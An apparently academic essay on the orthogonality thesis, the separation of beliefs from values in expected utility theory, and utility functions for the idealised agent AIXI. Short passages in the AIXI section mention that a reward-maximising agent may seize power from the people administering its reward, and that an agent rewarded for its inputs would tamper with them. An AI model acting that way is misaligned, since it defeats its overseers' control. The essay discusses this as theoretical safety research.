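# Can goals and planning ability be specified independently? What formal models of agents assume and show

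## What it means to specify a goal and a planner separately

In economics, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions by considering what they will lead to. Formal models of agents usually combine a goal with a procedure for working out which actions serve it. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave this picture a mathematical basis in the first half of the twentieth century. The picture includes the easily overlooked assumption that a designer can replace the goal or improve the procedure without changing the other. Writers on AI safety call a version of this assumption the orthogonality thesis. If goals and planning ability are independent, nobody can infer a machine's goal from the fact that it is very capable.

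### The parts of an agent

We can write an agent as Plan(M, U, c), where M is the world model, the agent's representation of what follows from its actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, builds M from two probability rules. One gives the probability of each observation in a given state of the world, and the other gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. If the model is wrong, an agent with a friendly goal can still cause harm. In Levine's example, a drone drops a pizza into traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

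The utility function U assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. When U is defined on whole histories, it can depend on how something happened as well as how it ended. A common special case is a reward function, which gives a number at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

Plan itself is the planner. It takes the other parts and returns a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it can meet. Given M, every policy π makes each history τ more or less probable; call that probability Q<sub>π</sub>(τ). The textbook planner returns a policy with the highest expected utility:

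$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\tau} Q_\pi(\tau)\, U(\tau)$$

This formula leaves out the budget c, which represents the agent's limits on computing time, memory, data or program length. Levine considers the formula's assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, show why c belongs in the specification. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, but choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A "calculatively" rational agent eventually returns the action that was right when it started thinking, like a chess program that finds the right move but takes perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They propose looking instead for the program that does as well as any program could on a given machine in a given task environment. The goal is now part of the problem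 that the program has to fit, so changing U may change which program is best for the same machine.

### A robot in three rooms

A robot starts in room B of a row of three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It has two steps, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 plans. Nothing in this world is random or hidden, so a fixed list of actions can replace a policy. One goal gives a point for finishing in C, and another gives a point for each step that ends in B.

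| Plan | Rooms that M predicts | Score for finishing in C | Score for time in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | A, A | 0 | 0 |
| left, right | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| left, stay | A, A | 0 | 0 |
| right, left | C, B | 0 | 1 |
| right, right | C, C | 1 | 0 |
| right, stay | C, C | 1 | 0 |
| stay, left | B, A | 0 | 1 |
| stay, right | B, C | 1 | 1 |
| stay, stay | B, B | 0 | 2 |

The program loops through the plans, using M to predict the rooms each plan leads to and U to score them, and keeps the best plan so far. For the first goal it returns "right, right", the first of three plans that tie for the best score. For the second it returns "stay, stay". Switching goals changes U and therefore the scores, but the loop and the predictions stay the same.

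With 20 steps, the robot has 3<sup>20</sup> possible plans, about 3.5 billion. If the budget c allows the program to examine only 1,000, the result depends on which ones it examines. Suppose it follows the order of the table, with left before right before stay and the last action changing fastest. The fifth plan, eighteen lefts and two rights, finishes in C and gets full marks. The best plan for time in B, staying put throughout, is last on the list. The first 1,000 plans all begin with thirteen lefts, and the best of them for time in B scores 6 out of a possible 20.

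If the order is reversed so that stay comes first, the first two plans include a top-scoring one for each goal. But this order works poorly for a patrol goal that gives a point for each trip from one end room to the other. The best plan makes 9 trips, and none of the first 1,000 makes more than 2. No fixed order works for every goal. The 3.5 billion plans produce about 55 million different sequences of rooms, and the first 1,000 plans in any order cover at most 1,000 of those sequences. For any sequence they miss, one can write a utility function that rewards only that sequence.

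When points add up room by room, a cleverer program can avoid going through whole plans. The corridor is then a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The program can work backwards from the last step and compare 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations of step, room and action, which is well within its budget. This method still relies on the goal's structure. If the program can score a plan only by submitting the whole plan, it has no such structure to use. A heuristic, a rule that guides search toward promising options without examining all of them, can help in that case, but one that works well for the patrol works poorly for sitting still.

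"Specified independently" can mean that the program takes U as a separate input, or that it performs equally well whatever U is. When the number of steps grows from 2 to 20, the program still takes U as a separate input, but it no longer performs equally well for every U, at least if it is a planner with a fixed order of search.

### Four claims about independence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, describes intelligence and final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any level of intelligence could therefore in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which in the notation above is the quality of M and Plan. The goal need not be sensible. Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's example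 of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still plan impeccably.

Bostrom makes some exceptions. Complex motives take up memory, and connecting them to decisions takes processing power, so a very unintelligent agent might be unable to have them. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the claim to what is logically possible. In a footnote, he says it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

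Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* concedes that the literal thesis is false and defends a narrower version. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use. If describing the goal takes five planets' worth of material, or checking it takes the agent twenty years each time, the agent will not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. He drops the idea that the two axes "freely vary" because it is hard to define, and claims instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside those exclusions. He distinguishes two readings of "can exist", that such an agent is possible in theory and that people could build it. He argues for the theoretical reading directly. For agents that people could build, he settles for the weaker conclusion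 that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivially true for machines whose designers write the utility function as a separate part of the program, because they can replace that part with another. The thesis is no longer trivial when the utility function is only an observer's summary of what the agent tends to prefer, and neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no obvious part to replace. In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong names two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines designed by humans. "Incompleteness" means that there are some goals no such machine could have, and "convergence" means that all such machines end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, although people who doubt the thesis often have convergence in mind.

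In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak thesis is that for any goal that can be pursued at all, some highly capable agent pursuing it is possible. The strong thesis adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, for example, should be able to make them at least as well as an equally intelligent agent that makes them for pay. The strong thesis does not imply that either agent could achieve every goal. Nobody knows how to make SHA512, a function that scrambles data into a short fingerprint, produce a chosen value. An agent whose goal is to make the SHA512 fingerprint of the universe's quantum state zero will therefore fail, as would a person whom rich aliens paid to try.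 The same applies to impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions as "difficulty of the goal". If an agent needed extra work to keep itself pursuing U, or to design a successor that would pursue U, he would count that against the thesis. This restriction keeps the strong thesis from being true by definition. The amount of extra difficulty the thesis allows is less settled. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that a paperclip maximiser about 95% as cognitively efficient as any rival with equal resources would be enough, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken the claim to require efficiency that approaches 100% as systems grow more sophisticated.

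Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at run time. Orthogonality in design means that a designer can build an agent for any chosen goal. Orthogonality at run time means that one finished agent can take any goal as an input and pursue it well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives what amounts to a formal version of the run-time property, restricted to a class of goals. Its agent is a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. For every goal made of at most n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is a permitted rate of failure.

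A small change to the corridor makes some of the four claims hold and others fail. Suppose a lock opens only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, and nobody knows the sequence. The weak thesis holds for the goal of opening the lock, since a robot with the right 20 moves in memory is possible. (Bostrom and Armstrong want agents that are capable in many situations, and a stored list is enough here only because the corridor offers just one.) Orthogonality in design fails for a designer who can test 1,000 sequences, because her chance of finding the right one is about one in 3.5 million. The strong thesis is unaffected, since a robot that opened locks for pay would have just as much trouble with this one.

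Refuting the strong thesis would take something like two robots with the same M and the same c, one whose U counts patrol trips and another whose U counts tokens and which receives a token for every trip. If the first robot had to do worse at patrolling than the second, then pursuing the patrol for its own sake would be harder than pursuing it for tokens. Nothing in the corridor example suggests that it would be. But a goal that the designer could choose freely may not be changeable at run time. A robot that stores only the plan "stay, stay, stay…" performs perfectly if its goal is to spend time in B, and the same designer could as easily have stored a patrol plan. If the finished robot is given the patrol goal, however, it still stays in B.

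### Four ways in which independence can fail

Some goals cannot be expressed in the agent's terms. The robot's M contains only rooms, so no utility function on its histories corresponds to "keep the carpet in C clean". Arbital gives a more serious example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with limited computing time and program length whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data. Giving it a goal about diamonds in the outside world would require changing more than U. Yudkowsky does not consider this a counterexample, because he claims only that at least one suitable design exists. It is still an obstacle for a designer who has to use that architecture.

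One goal may also take more computation to plan for than another, as the patrol does when the program tries "stay" first. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) goes much further, arguing that separating intelligence from values exposes any agent to a combinatorial explosion in what it must search. Extra computation alone is compatible with the strong thesis, which allows goals to differ in difficulty, but it contradicts the idea that one planner with a fixed amount of computation will serve all goals equally well.

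What an agent learns and remembers can also depend on its goal. A robot trained only to stay in B may never learn what lies to the right, and Millidge points out that systems trained end to end on one reward can discard information needed for another goal.

The remaining failure is that an observer cannot identify an agent's goal and planner from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as a function from reward functions to policies, with the environment held fixed. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy in question. A less trivial example reverses both the goal and the planner. Suppose the robot goes right twice and finishes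 in C. It may want to be in C and plan well, or it may want to be anywhere else and have a planner that always picks the worst plan available. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every corridor, so watching for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not help either, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The observer therefore has to assume something about the goal or the planner. The designer of a robot with a separate U knows which part she wrote as the goal, but for an agent produced by training or evolution, the division into U and Plan may exist only in the observer's description.

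## Expected utility theory: how axioms separate beliefs from values

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not tell an agent's goal apart from its planner. Even if we assume that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, we don't know what it believes or wants. The classical theorems of decision theory show how far an agent's preferences determine each.

### When the probabilities come from outside

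Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known. Their agent ranks lotteries, each of which lists some outcomes and the chance of each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the four axioms on this ranking. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. Under independence, an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a flip of the same coin between a banana and chocolate. Under continuity, if the banana ranks between the apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes the flip between an apple and chocolate exactly as good as a banana for sure.

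An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function reproduces its ranking by expected utility. The break-even coin also measures that function. For example, a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella might assign utility 0 to getting soaked and 8 to walking with free hands on a dry day. If she is indifferent between having the umbrella in the rain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the free-handed walk and a 1/4 chance of the soaking, then having the umbrella in the rain has utility 6. If she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella on a dry day and an even chance of each, then carrying it on a dry day has utility 4. The values 0 and 8 are arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would leave her choices unchanged. The theorem makes the utility function unique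 except for these changes.

The axioms don't specify which outcome an agent should rank highest, so a commuter who loves getting soaked can satisfy all four. This is why the theorem seems to support the orthogonality thesis. But it can't show that an agent's beliefs and values are separable, because it doesn't include the agent's own beliefs.

### Savage gets probabilities from bets

Leonard Savage's 1954 system starts without probabilities. It has consequences and states, each of which settles everything the agent is unsure of. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent ranks all such acts, including ones nobody could perform. Savage then infers the agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. If the commuter likes €10 and doesn't care whether she wins it when it rains or when it stays dry, Savage gives each event a probability of 1/2. Comparisons with finer and finer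 events determine the probabilities of all other events. Events with known probabilities can then replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's coins in measuring utility.

Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, list the seven postulates behind this. Preferences satisfy them exactly when they have an expected utility representation with a bounded utility function, unique up to scale and origin, and a single probability measure. Two of the postulates concern the border between belief and value:

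- The third says that if the agent prefers one consequence to another outright, she also prefers it given any event that makes a difference to her choices.
- The fourth says that if she would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B, she would do the same with any other prize.

Harju and colleagues build an agent that violates only the fourth postulate. Of its three grades of consequence, the lowest is worth 0, the highest is worth 3, and the middle one is worth 1 in odd-numbered states and 2 in even-numbered states. Odd and even states are equally probable. The agent is indifferent between betting on odd and even when the prize is the highest grade, but it bets on even when the prize is the middle grade. Someone who saw only the bets for the middle grade would conclude that the agent considers even-numbered states more likely. The agent still satisfies the third postulate because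 the three grades keep their order in every state.

The third postulate also turned out to be redundant in the full system. Hartmann proved in 2020 that the other six imply it, and Harju and colleagues show that none of those six can go. (When there are only finitely many consequences, the seventh postulate is unnecessary and the third does independent work again.)

The umbrella example shows that Savage did not fully recover both beliefs and values from choices alone, although he seems to have done so.

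### Exchanging belief for value

If rain and dry weather each have probability 1/2, the utilities above give taking the umbrella an expected utility of 5 and going without it 4. We could then raise the probability of rain to 2/3 and halve every utility in rain, or raise the probability to 99% and divide the original rain utilities by 99.

| Probability of rain | Umbrella in rain, in dry | No umbrella in rain, in dry | Expected utility with and without |
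|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5 and 4 |
| 2/3 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | 10/3 and 8/3 |
| 99/100 | 0.06, 4 | 0, 8 | 0.10 and 0.08 |

She takes the umbrella in every row. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general recipe. Start from a probability π and a utility u, choose any positive (and bounded) weight γ(s) for each state s, and set

$$\hat{\pi}(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)}{E(\gamma)}, \qquad \hat{u}(x,s)=\frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}$$

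where E(γ) is the average weight under π. A state contributes its probability times its utility, so γ cancels, and all that happens is that every expected utility shrinks or grows by the same factor. In the second row γ is 2 for rain and 1 for dry, the average is 3/2, and 5 and 4 become two-thirds of what they were.

Watching her learn doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. The commuter in the first row raises her probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3, and the one in the second raises hers from 2/3 to 4/5. Both now find the umbrella twice as good as going without.

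Savage's postulates do not rule out the second row, even though it makes utility depend on the state. They restrict preferences, so two descriptions of the same preferences either both satisfy them or both violate them. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) makes this point for the third and fourth postulates. Dividing all utilities in rain by 2 does not change their order in rain, and the higher probability of rain offsets the smaller utility differences in every bet. The fourth postulate does exclude the uneven dependence in the odd-and-even example, where one prize changes its value relative to the others.

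The second row is excluded only by the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Karni objects that no choice could refute this convention. Savage's probability is unique among the representations that follow it.

For bets on money, the convention that utility is the same in every state determines an agent's probabilities only if we also specify the currency. Baccelli shows this with an example adapted from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a euro buys one dollar if some event E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. An agent who values dollars equally in both cases and gives E probability 1/2 makes the same bets as one who values euros equally in both cases and gives E probability 1/3.

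Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong orthogonality thesis, builds an argument on this exchange. Taylor takes any yes-or-no fact e, doubles the weight of the worlds where e holds, rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, and halves the utility of outcomes in those worlds. The second row of the table shows the result when e is rain. Taylor argues from this that beliefs and values are "dual", in that complexity can move from one to the other.

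Taylor writes the new utility U′(o) as a function of the outcome o, but the definition divides by a number that depends on whether e holds in the world w. U′ is therefore a function of outcomes only if the outcomes include enough detail. Each of the four umbrella outcomes belongs to one kind of weather, so we can assign them 3, 4, 0 and 8 without mentioning the state. But someone can receive ten euros in any weather, and U′ would have to give that outcome two values. In Savage's framework every consequence has this problem, because for each one there is an act that produces it in every state, including an act that gets you soaked on a dry day. Schwarz, in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, remarks that it matters little whether utilities attach to consequences or to whole worlds, as long as the consequences include everything the agent may care about. Taylor's construction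 needs either outcomes that detailed or a utility function that takes the state as an argument.

I don't think this sinks the argument, and plenty of people have reason to want state-dependent utilities anyway.

 Money may be worth less to someone who is very ill, for example, and any account of health insurance has to allow for that.

### Choices that would reveal the split

Allowing it means that choices no longer reveal beliefs, and Karni points to a practical problem this causes. An insurer who gets a client's probabilities and utilities wrong may still predict her present choices correctly. But if the client can affect the risk, the insurer may mispredict what she will do after new information arrives, and may sell her a policy that she is happy to accept but that gives her the wrong incentives.

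Influence over the risk also offers a solution. If the commuter has the umbrella in hand and can set the weather with a button, she chooses rain in the first row of the table, where rain is worth 6 to her and dry weather is worth 4. In the second row she chooses dry weather, which is worth 4 to her, over rain, which is worth 3. Baccelli traces the idea to the economist Jacques Drèze, who concluded in 1961 that choices can determine the probability of an event only when the agent can influence it.

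Going from the first row to the second multiplies the probability of rain by 4/3 and that of dry by 2/3, and the results sum to one because rain started at 1/2. If another act lowers the chance of rain to 1/4, the same factors give 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. Rescaling that act's probabilities to sum to one would raise its expected utility by a fifth compared with the others, which could change the ranking. Baccelli proves that if there are n states and n acts with linearly independent probabilities, no alternative set of factors is possible. The proof assumes that influencing the state doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, and that utility doesn't depend on the state in a way that varies from act to act. Without the second assumption, alternative factors are possible again.

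Baccelli also disputes that influence is necessary. Some agents hold a set of probability distributions and judge each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. They can't affect the weather, but the distribution they use still changes from act to act, so the same proof can apply. The ambiguity remains for an ordinary expected utility maximiser who can't affect the state.

Another approach is to collect more preferences from the agent. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derive probability and utility without restricting how preferences in one state relate to those in another. In a later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the agent also ranks lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and a consequence. For example, the commuter might choose between having an umbrella in the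 rain for certain and a lottery with equal chances of getting soaked in the rain and walking free-handed in the dry. Under the first row she takes the sure thing (6 against 4), and under the second she takes the lottery (4 against 3). *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two such systems and finds that one, which relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, doesn't guarantee a unique probability for the agent.

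Nobody can give the commuter a lottery over the weather, so her answers are more like testimony than choices. In a 2008 model, Karni tries to rely on choices by letting people influence the risk. A patient sees a cholesterol result, picks a diet and places a bet on her future health. Some bets exactly offset the direct effect of good or bad health on her well-being, and Karni's axioms let an observer identify these bets from her choices. The model uses them in place of the convention that a fixed payoff has a fixed utility.

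### Jeffrey, Bolker and the tilted axes

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops the division into states and consequences. Probability and desirability both apply to events, such as "it rains and I have my umbrella", and the agent's own acts are events too. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* gives Jeffrey's central rule. If A and B can't both happen, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them happens. Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for preferences of this kind. Samet and Schmeidler's *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (2019) links such preferences to Savage's model by fixing an act and writing its consequence into the description of each state.

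Demski, in *Probability is real, and value is complex*, draws the resulting ambiguity as a picture, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event becomes an arrow with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and Q = P × V as the vertical one, where V is its expected utility. To combine two events that exclude each other, add their arrows. The expected utility of an event is the slope of its arrow, so preferences depend only on which arrows are steeper. We can therefore replace the coordinates by

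$$P' = aP + bQ, \qquad Q' = cP + dQ, \qquad ad - bc > 0$$

and keep every preference, provided that no event ends up with a negative probability. Rotating the picture is one such change, which Demski calls a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

A simpler change from the same family can be applied to the umbrella example. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, so that each combination has probability 1/4. The change keeps Q, replaces P with P′ = P − Q/10, and then rescales both so that the probabilities sum to one.

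| Event | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 1/4 | 6 | 2/11 | 15 |
| Umbrella, dry | 1/4 | 4 | 3/11 | 20/3 |
| No umbrella, rain | 1/4 | 0 | 5/11 | 0 |
| No umbrella, dry | 1/4 | 8 | 1/11 | 40 |

The umbrella is now worth 10 and going without is worth 20/3, so she still takes it. But she now believes the chance of rain is 2/5 if she takes the umbrella and 5/6 if she doesn't, as if carrying it kept the rain away. Demski finds the same kind of spurious correlation in his own example, a choice between two paths, and admits that he has no good intuitive explanation of what such an agent is thinking. Savage's framework can't represent this correlation, because it gives the states the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

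This freedom is limited, because P − Q/10 stays positive only while every event is worth less than 10. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, adding any nonzero multiple of Q to P makes some probability negative, so the probability function is unique.

Taylor presents the halving construction as a simple example of Demski's idea, but the two preserve different preferences. Halving the rain utilities lowers "umbrella, rain" from 6 to 3 and leaves "umbrella, dry" at 4, which reverses the preference between them. No Jeffrey-Bolker transformation does that. Taylor's exchange preserves only choices between acts that don't affect the weather, so a choice of Drèze's kind, between acts that do, can reveal it. No such choice can reveal Demski's exchange, because it preserves every preference between events.

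### What a designer can still choose

Taylor applies the duality to orthogonality. She argues that an agent of a given intelligence probably can't have just any beliefs and, because beliefs and values are interchangeable, probably can't have just any values either. She rates this argument below another of hers, and it has a gap.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the orthodox approach as taking preferences as fundamental and deriving probability and utility from them. A designer, such as the one who wrote the corridor robot's U, works in the other direction. She enters either a probability of 1/2 with utilities 6, 4, 0 and 8, or a probability of 2/3 with utilities 3, 4, 0 and 8. The preferences follow from those numbers, even if no observer could tell from the preferences which set she entered.

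The exchange even works in the designer's favour. Suppose that competence forces the agent to hold certain beliefs P, and the designer wants it to choose as if it had beliefs P\* and utility U\*. She can give it the utility

$$U(x,s)=\frac{P^*(s)}{P(s)}\,U^*(x,s)$$

and it will rank every act as she wanted, as long as P gives no state a probability of zero and U may depend on the state. Restricting the beliefs therefore doesn't restrict the choices that a utility function can produce. (Whether the agent could compute those choices on a budget is another matter, and the theorems don't count computing steps.)

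Taylor anticipates part of this reply, that some component of an agent's beliefs may be as free as its values while the rest improves with reasoning, but doubts that real agents divide so neatly. The umbrella example shows why this doubt deserves attention. If the commuter with probability 2/3 and utilities 3, 4, 0 and 8 finds a mistake in her reasoning, she might lower her probability of rain to 1/2 without any new evidence about the weather. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 3.5 and going without it has 4, so she leaves it at home. The commuter who started at 1/2 with utilities 6, 4, 0 and 8 has nothing to correct and still takes hers.

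Two agents that always made the same choices about umbrellas now choose differently because one of them thought harder. How a designer divides an agent's preferences into beliefs and values therefore affects what the agent later does, and she has to write the utility function to suit the beliefs the agent will hold after it has corrected itself. Standard theory also assumes that the agent's values stay fixed as it corrects its beliefs. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, drop that assumption. They extend the Jeffrey-Bolker framework to agents that refine their values as well as their beliefs. They also prove a version, for values, of the theorem that information is worth having.

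## AIXI: an agent with unlimited computation and a free choice of utility function

The designer in the umbrella example had to guess which beliefs her agent would hold after correcting its mistakes. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing time, so it makes no reasoning mistakes, and a formula fixes its initial beliefs. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting sequences. No computer can run AIXI, but it is the standard example of an agent whose goal can be changed without changing anything else. Arbital cites formulas of this kind, for agents larger than their environments, as cases where orthogonality is plainly true.

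### Building the agent

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy chooses the next action based on this history. The environment need not be an MDP, because the next percept may depend on the whole history.

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could simulate, including random ones. Each candidate ν gives a probability for every percept, given the history and the latest action. (Strictly, a program only has to approximate these probabilities from below, a property called lower semicomputability.) AIXI gives each candidate a starting weight of 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum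 of all the candidates, written ξ, is the agent's world model. As percepts arrive, candidates that predicted them badly lose weight, and any candidate that gave them zero probability drops to zero weight.

AIXI then follows a policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_t r_t\Big]$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and the discount factors γ<sub>t</sub> have a finite sum, so rewards in the far future count for little.

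Suppose the corridor robot starts in room B and only two candidates are left. In the first, every door is open. In the second, the door to C is stuck, so a robot that moves right stays in B. The second candidate's program is two bits longer, which gives it a quarter of the first's weight, so the robot assigns a probability of 80% to the door being open. If the robot gets a point for being in C after one step, moving right is worth 0.8 points on average and the other moves are worth 0. If it instead gets a point for being in B, staying is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0.2. The robot uses the same 80% probability for both goals.

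### Where the utility function goes

The reward total depends only on the history h, so any other function of the history can take its place. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the general case:

$$\pi^{u} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[u(h)\big]$$

The utility function u appears once, and the candidates, their weights and the search over policies don't refer to it. Wyeth and Hutter have a safety reason for wanting this version, because an agent that maximises reward may seize power from the people who administer the reward, whatever they choose to reward.

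The designer can't use every u, because some have no best policy. Suppose u is 1 − 1/t if the robot first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher utility, but waiting forever gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which means that after enough steps, nothing that happens later can change the utility by much. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous u is also bounded. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but some discontinuous utilities have one too. "Never enter room A" is discontinuous because the robot can fail by entering A at any step, however late, yet a robot that always stays in room B fully achieves the goal.

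For a program to approximate the agent's expected utility from below, it must also be able to approximate u from below. This requirement is mild compared with the computation AIXI itself needs. With unlimited computing time, the robot no longer has to choose which 1,000 plans to examine, and planning a patrol is as easy as planning to sit still. AIXI is also outside its environment. A program can approximate every candidate environment, but AIXI is not computable, so the usual construction has no candidate environment that contains AIXI itself. AIXI interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts, so nothing in the environment can change u. The models of self-modification in the next section allow such changes.

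### What a history is worth when the predictions stop

General utility functions raise a question that was less apparent with rewards, about programs in the mixture that stop producing percepts after a while. Once a program stops, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than one. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them in the mixture.

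On one interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. A dead agent collects no more reward, so its total is what it had collected before it died. A general utility function u has no such default, so the designer has to assign a utility to every history that ends early.

Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 each time. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a one-half chance of ending before the reward arrives. With rewards discounted by half at every step, always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

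Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. The agent considers every way the history might have continued and assumes the worst. In the perilous environment the smallest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. The rewards are the same under both treatments, but the agent's choice depends on how it interprets a program that has stopped producing output.

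The possibility of death also makes AIXI's behavior depend on where the zero point of reward is set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ignores a constant added to all its utilities, but *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) points out that AIXI does respond when someone subtracts a constant from every reward. If each reward in the perilous environment falls by 2, action 1 gives −1 and action 2 gives 0, and the agent now prefers the action that may kill it. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because a history that ends early contains fewer rewards, so its total falls by less. A designer who assumes the zero point is arbitrary could therefore make the agent suicidal by accident.

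The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous u from below, it can also approximate the agent's expected utility from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Under either reading, the designer can't finish writing u without knowing how the world model treats programs that stop.

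### Why AIXI-tl can't easily want diamonds

Hutter also described a computable variant, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It first looks for programs that provably never overstate the reward they will collect. At each turn it runs the programs it found and follows the one with the highest estimate. According to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI-tl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. Its computing time is of the order of t·2<sup>l</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup> times t when l is 100.

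Even with unlimited computation, AIXI has the problem with diamonds that Arbital points out, so the problem has little to do with speed. Suppose two candidate environments send the robot identical percepts whatever it does. In one, a diamond lies in room C, and in the other, somebody has hung a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. Every u defined on histories gives the two the same score. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, adds that an agent rewarded for its inputs would tamper with them if it could, and see good things instead of bringing them about. He describes an earlier proposal by a writer called Anja, which makes utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its inputs. This helps if the robot hangs the photograph itself, since the history then includes that action, but not if somebody else hangs it.

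A designer can get around this restriction by letting u(h) be the expected number of diamonds given the history h. If the percepts so far make a real diamond 90% likely, the history gets 0.9. The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* confirms that this rewriting preserves expected utility. It doesn't preserve regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start, because that agent now has to score histories as if it didn't know where the diamonds were. The post also finds that some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn about without further assumptions.

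The new u takes more work to write than the old one. Computing the expected number of diamonds requires a rule that finds the diamonds in every program in the mixture, and most of those programs have no variable named "diamonds". (A later section covers how a goal keeps its meaning when the world model changes.) The expectation also depends on the weights in ξ, so a designer who changes the prior (the starting weights) has to recompute u as well.

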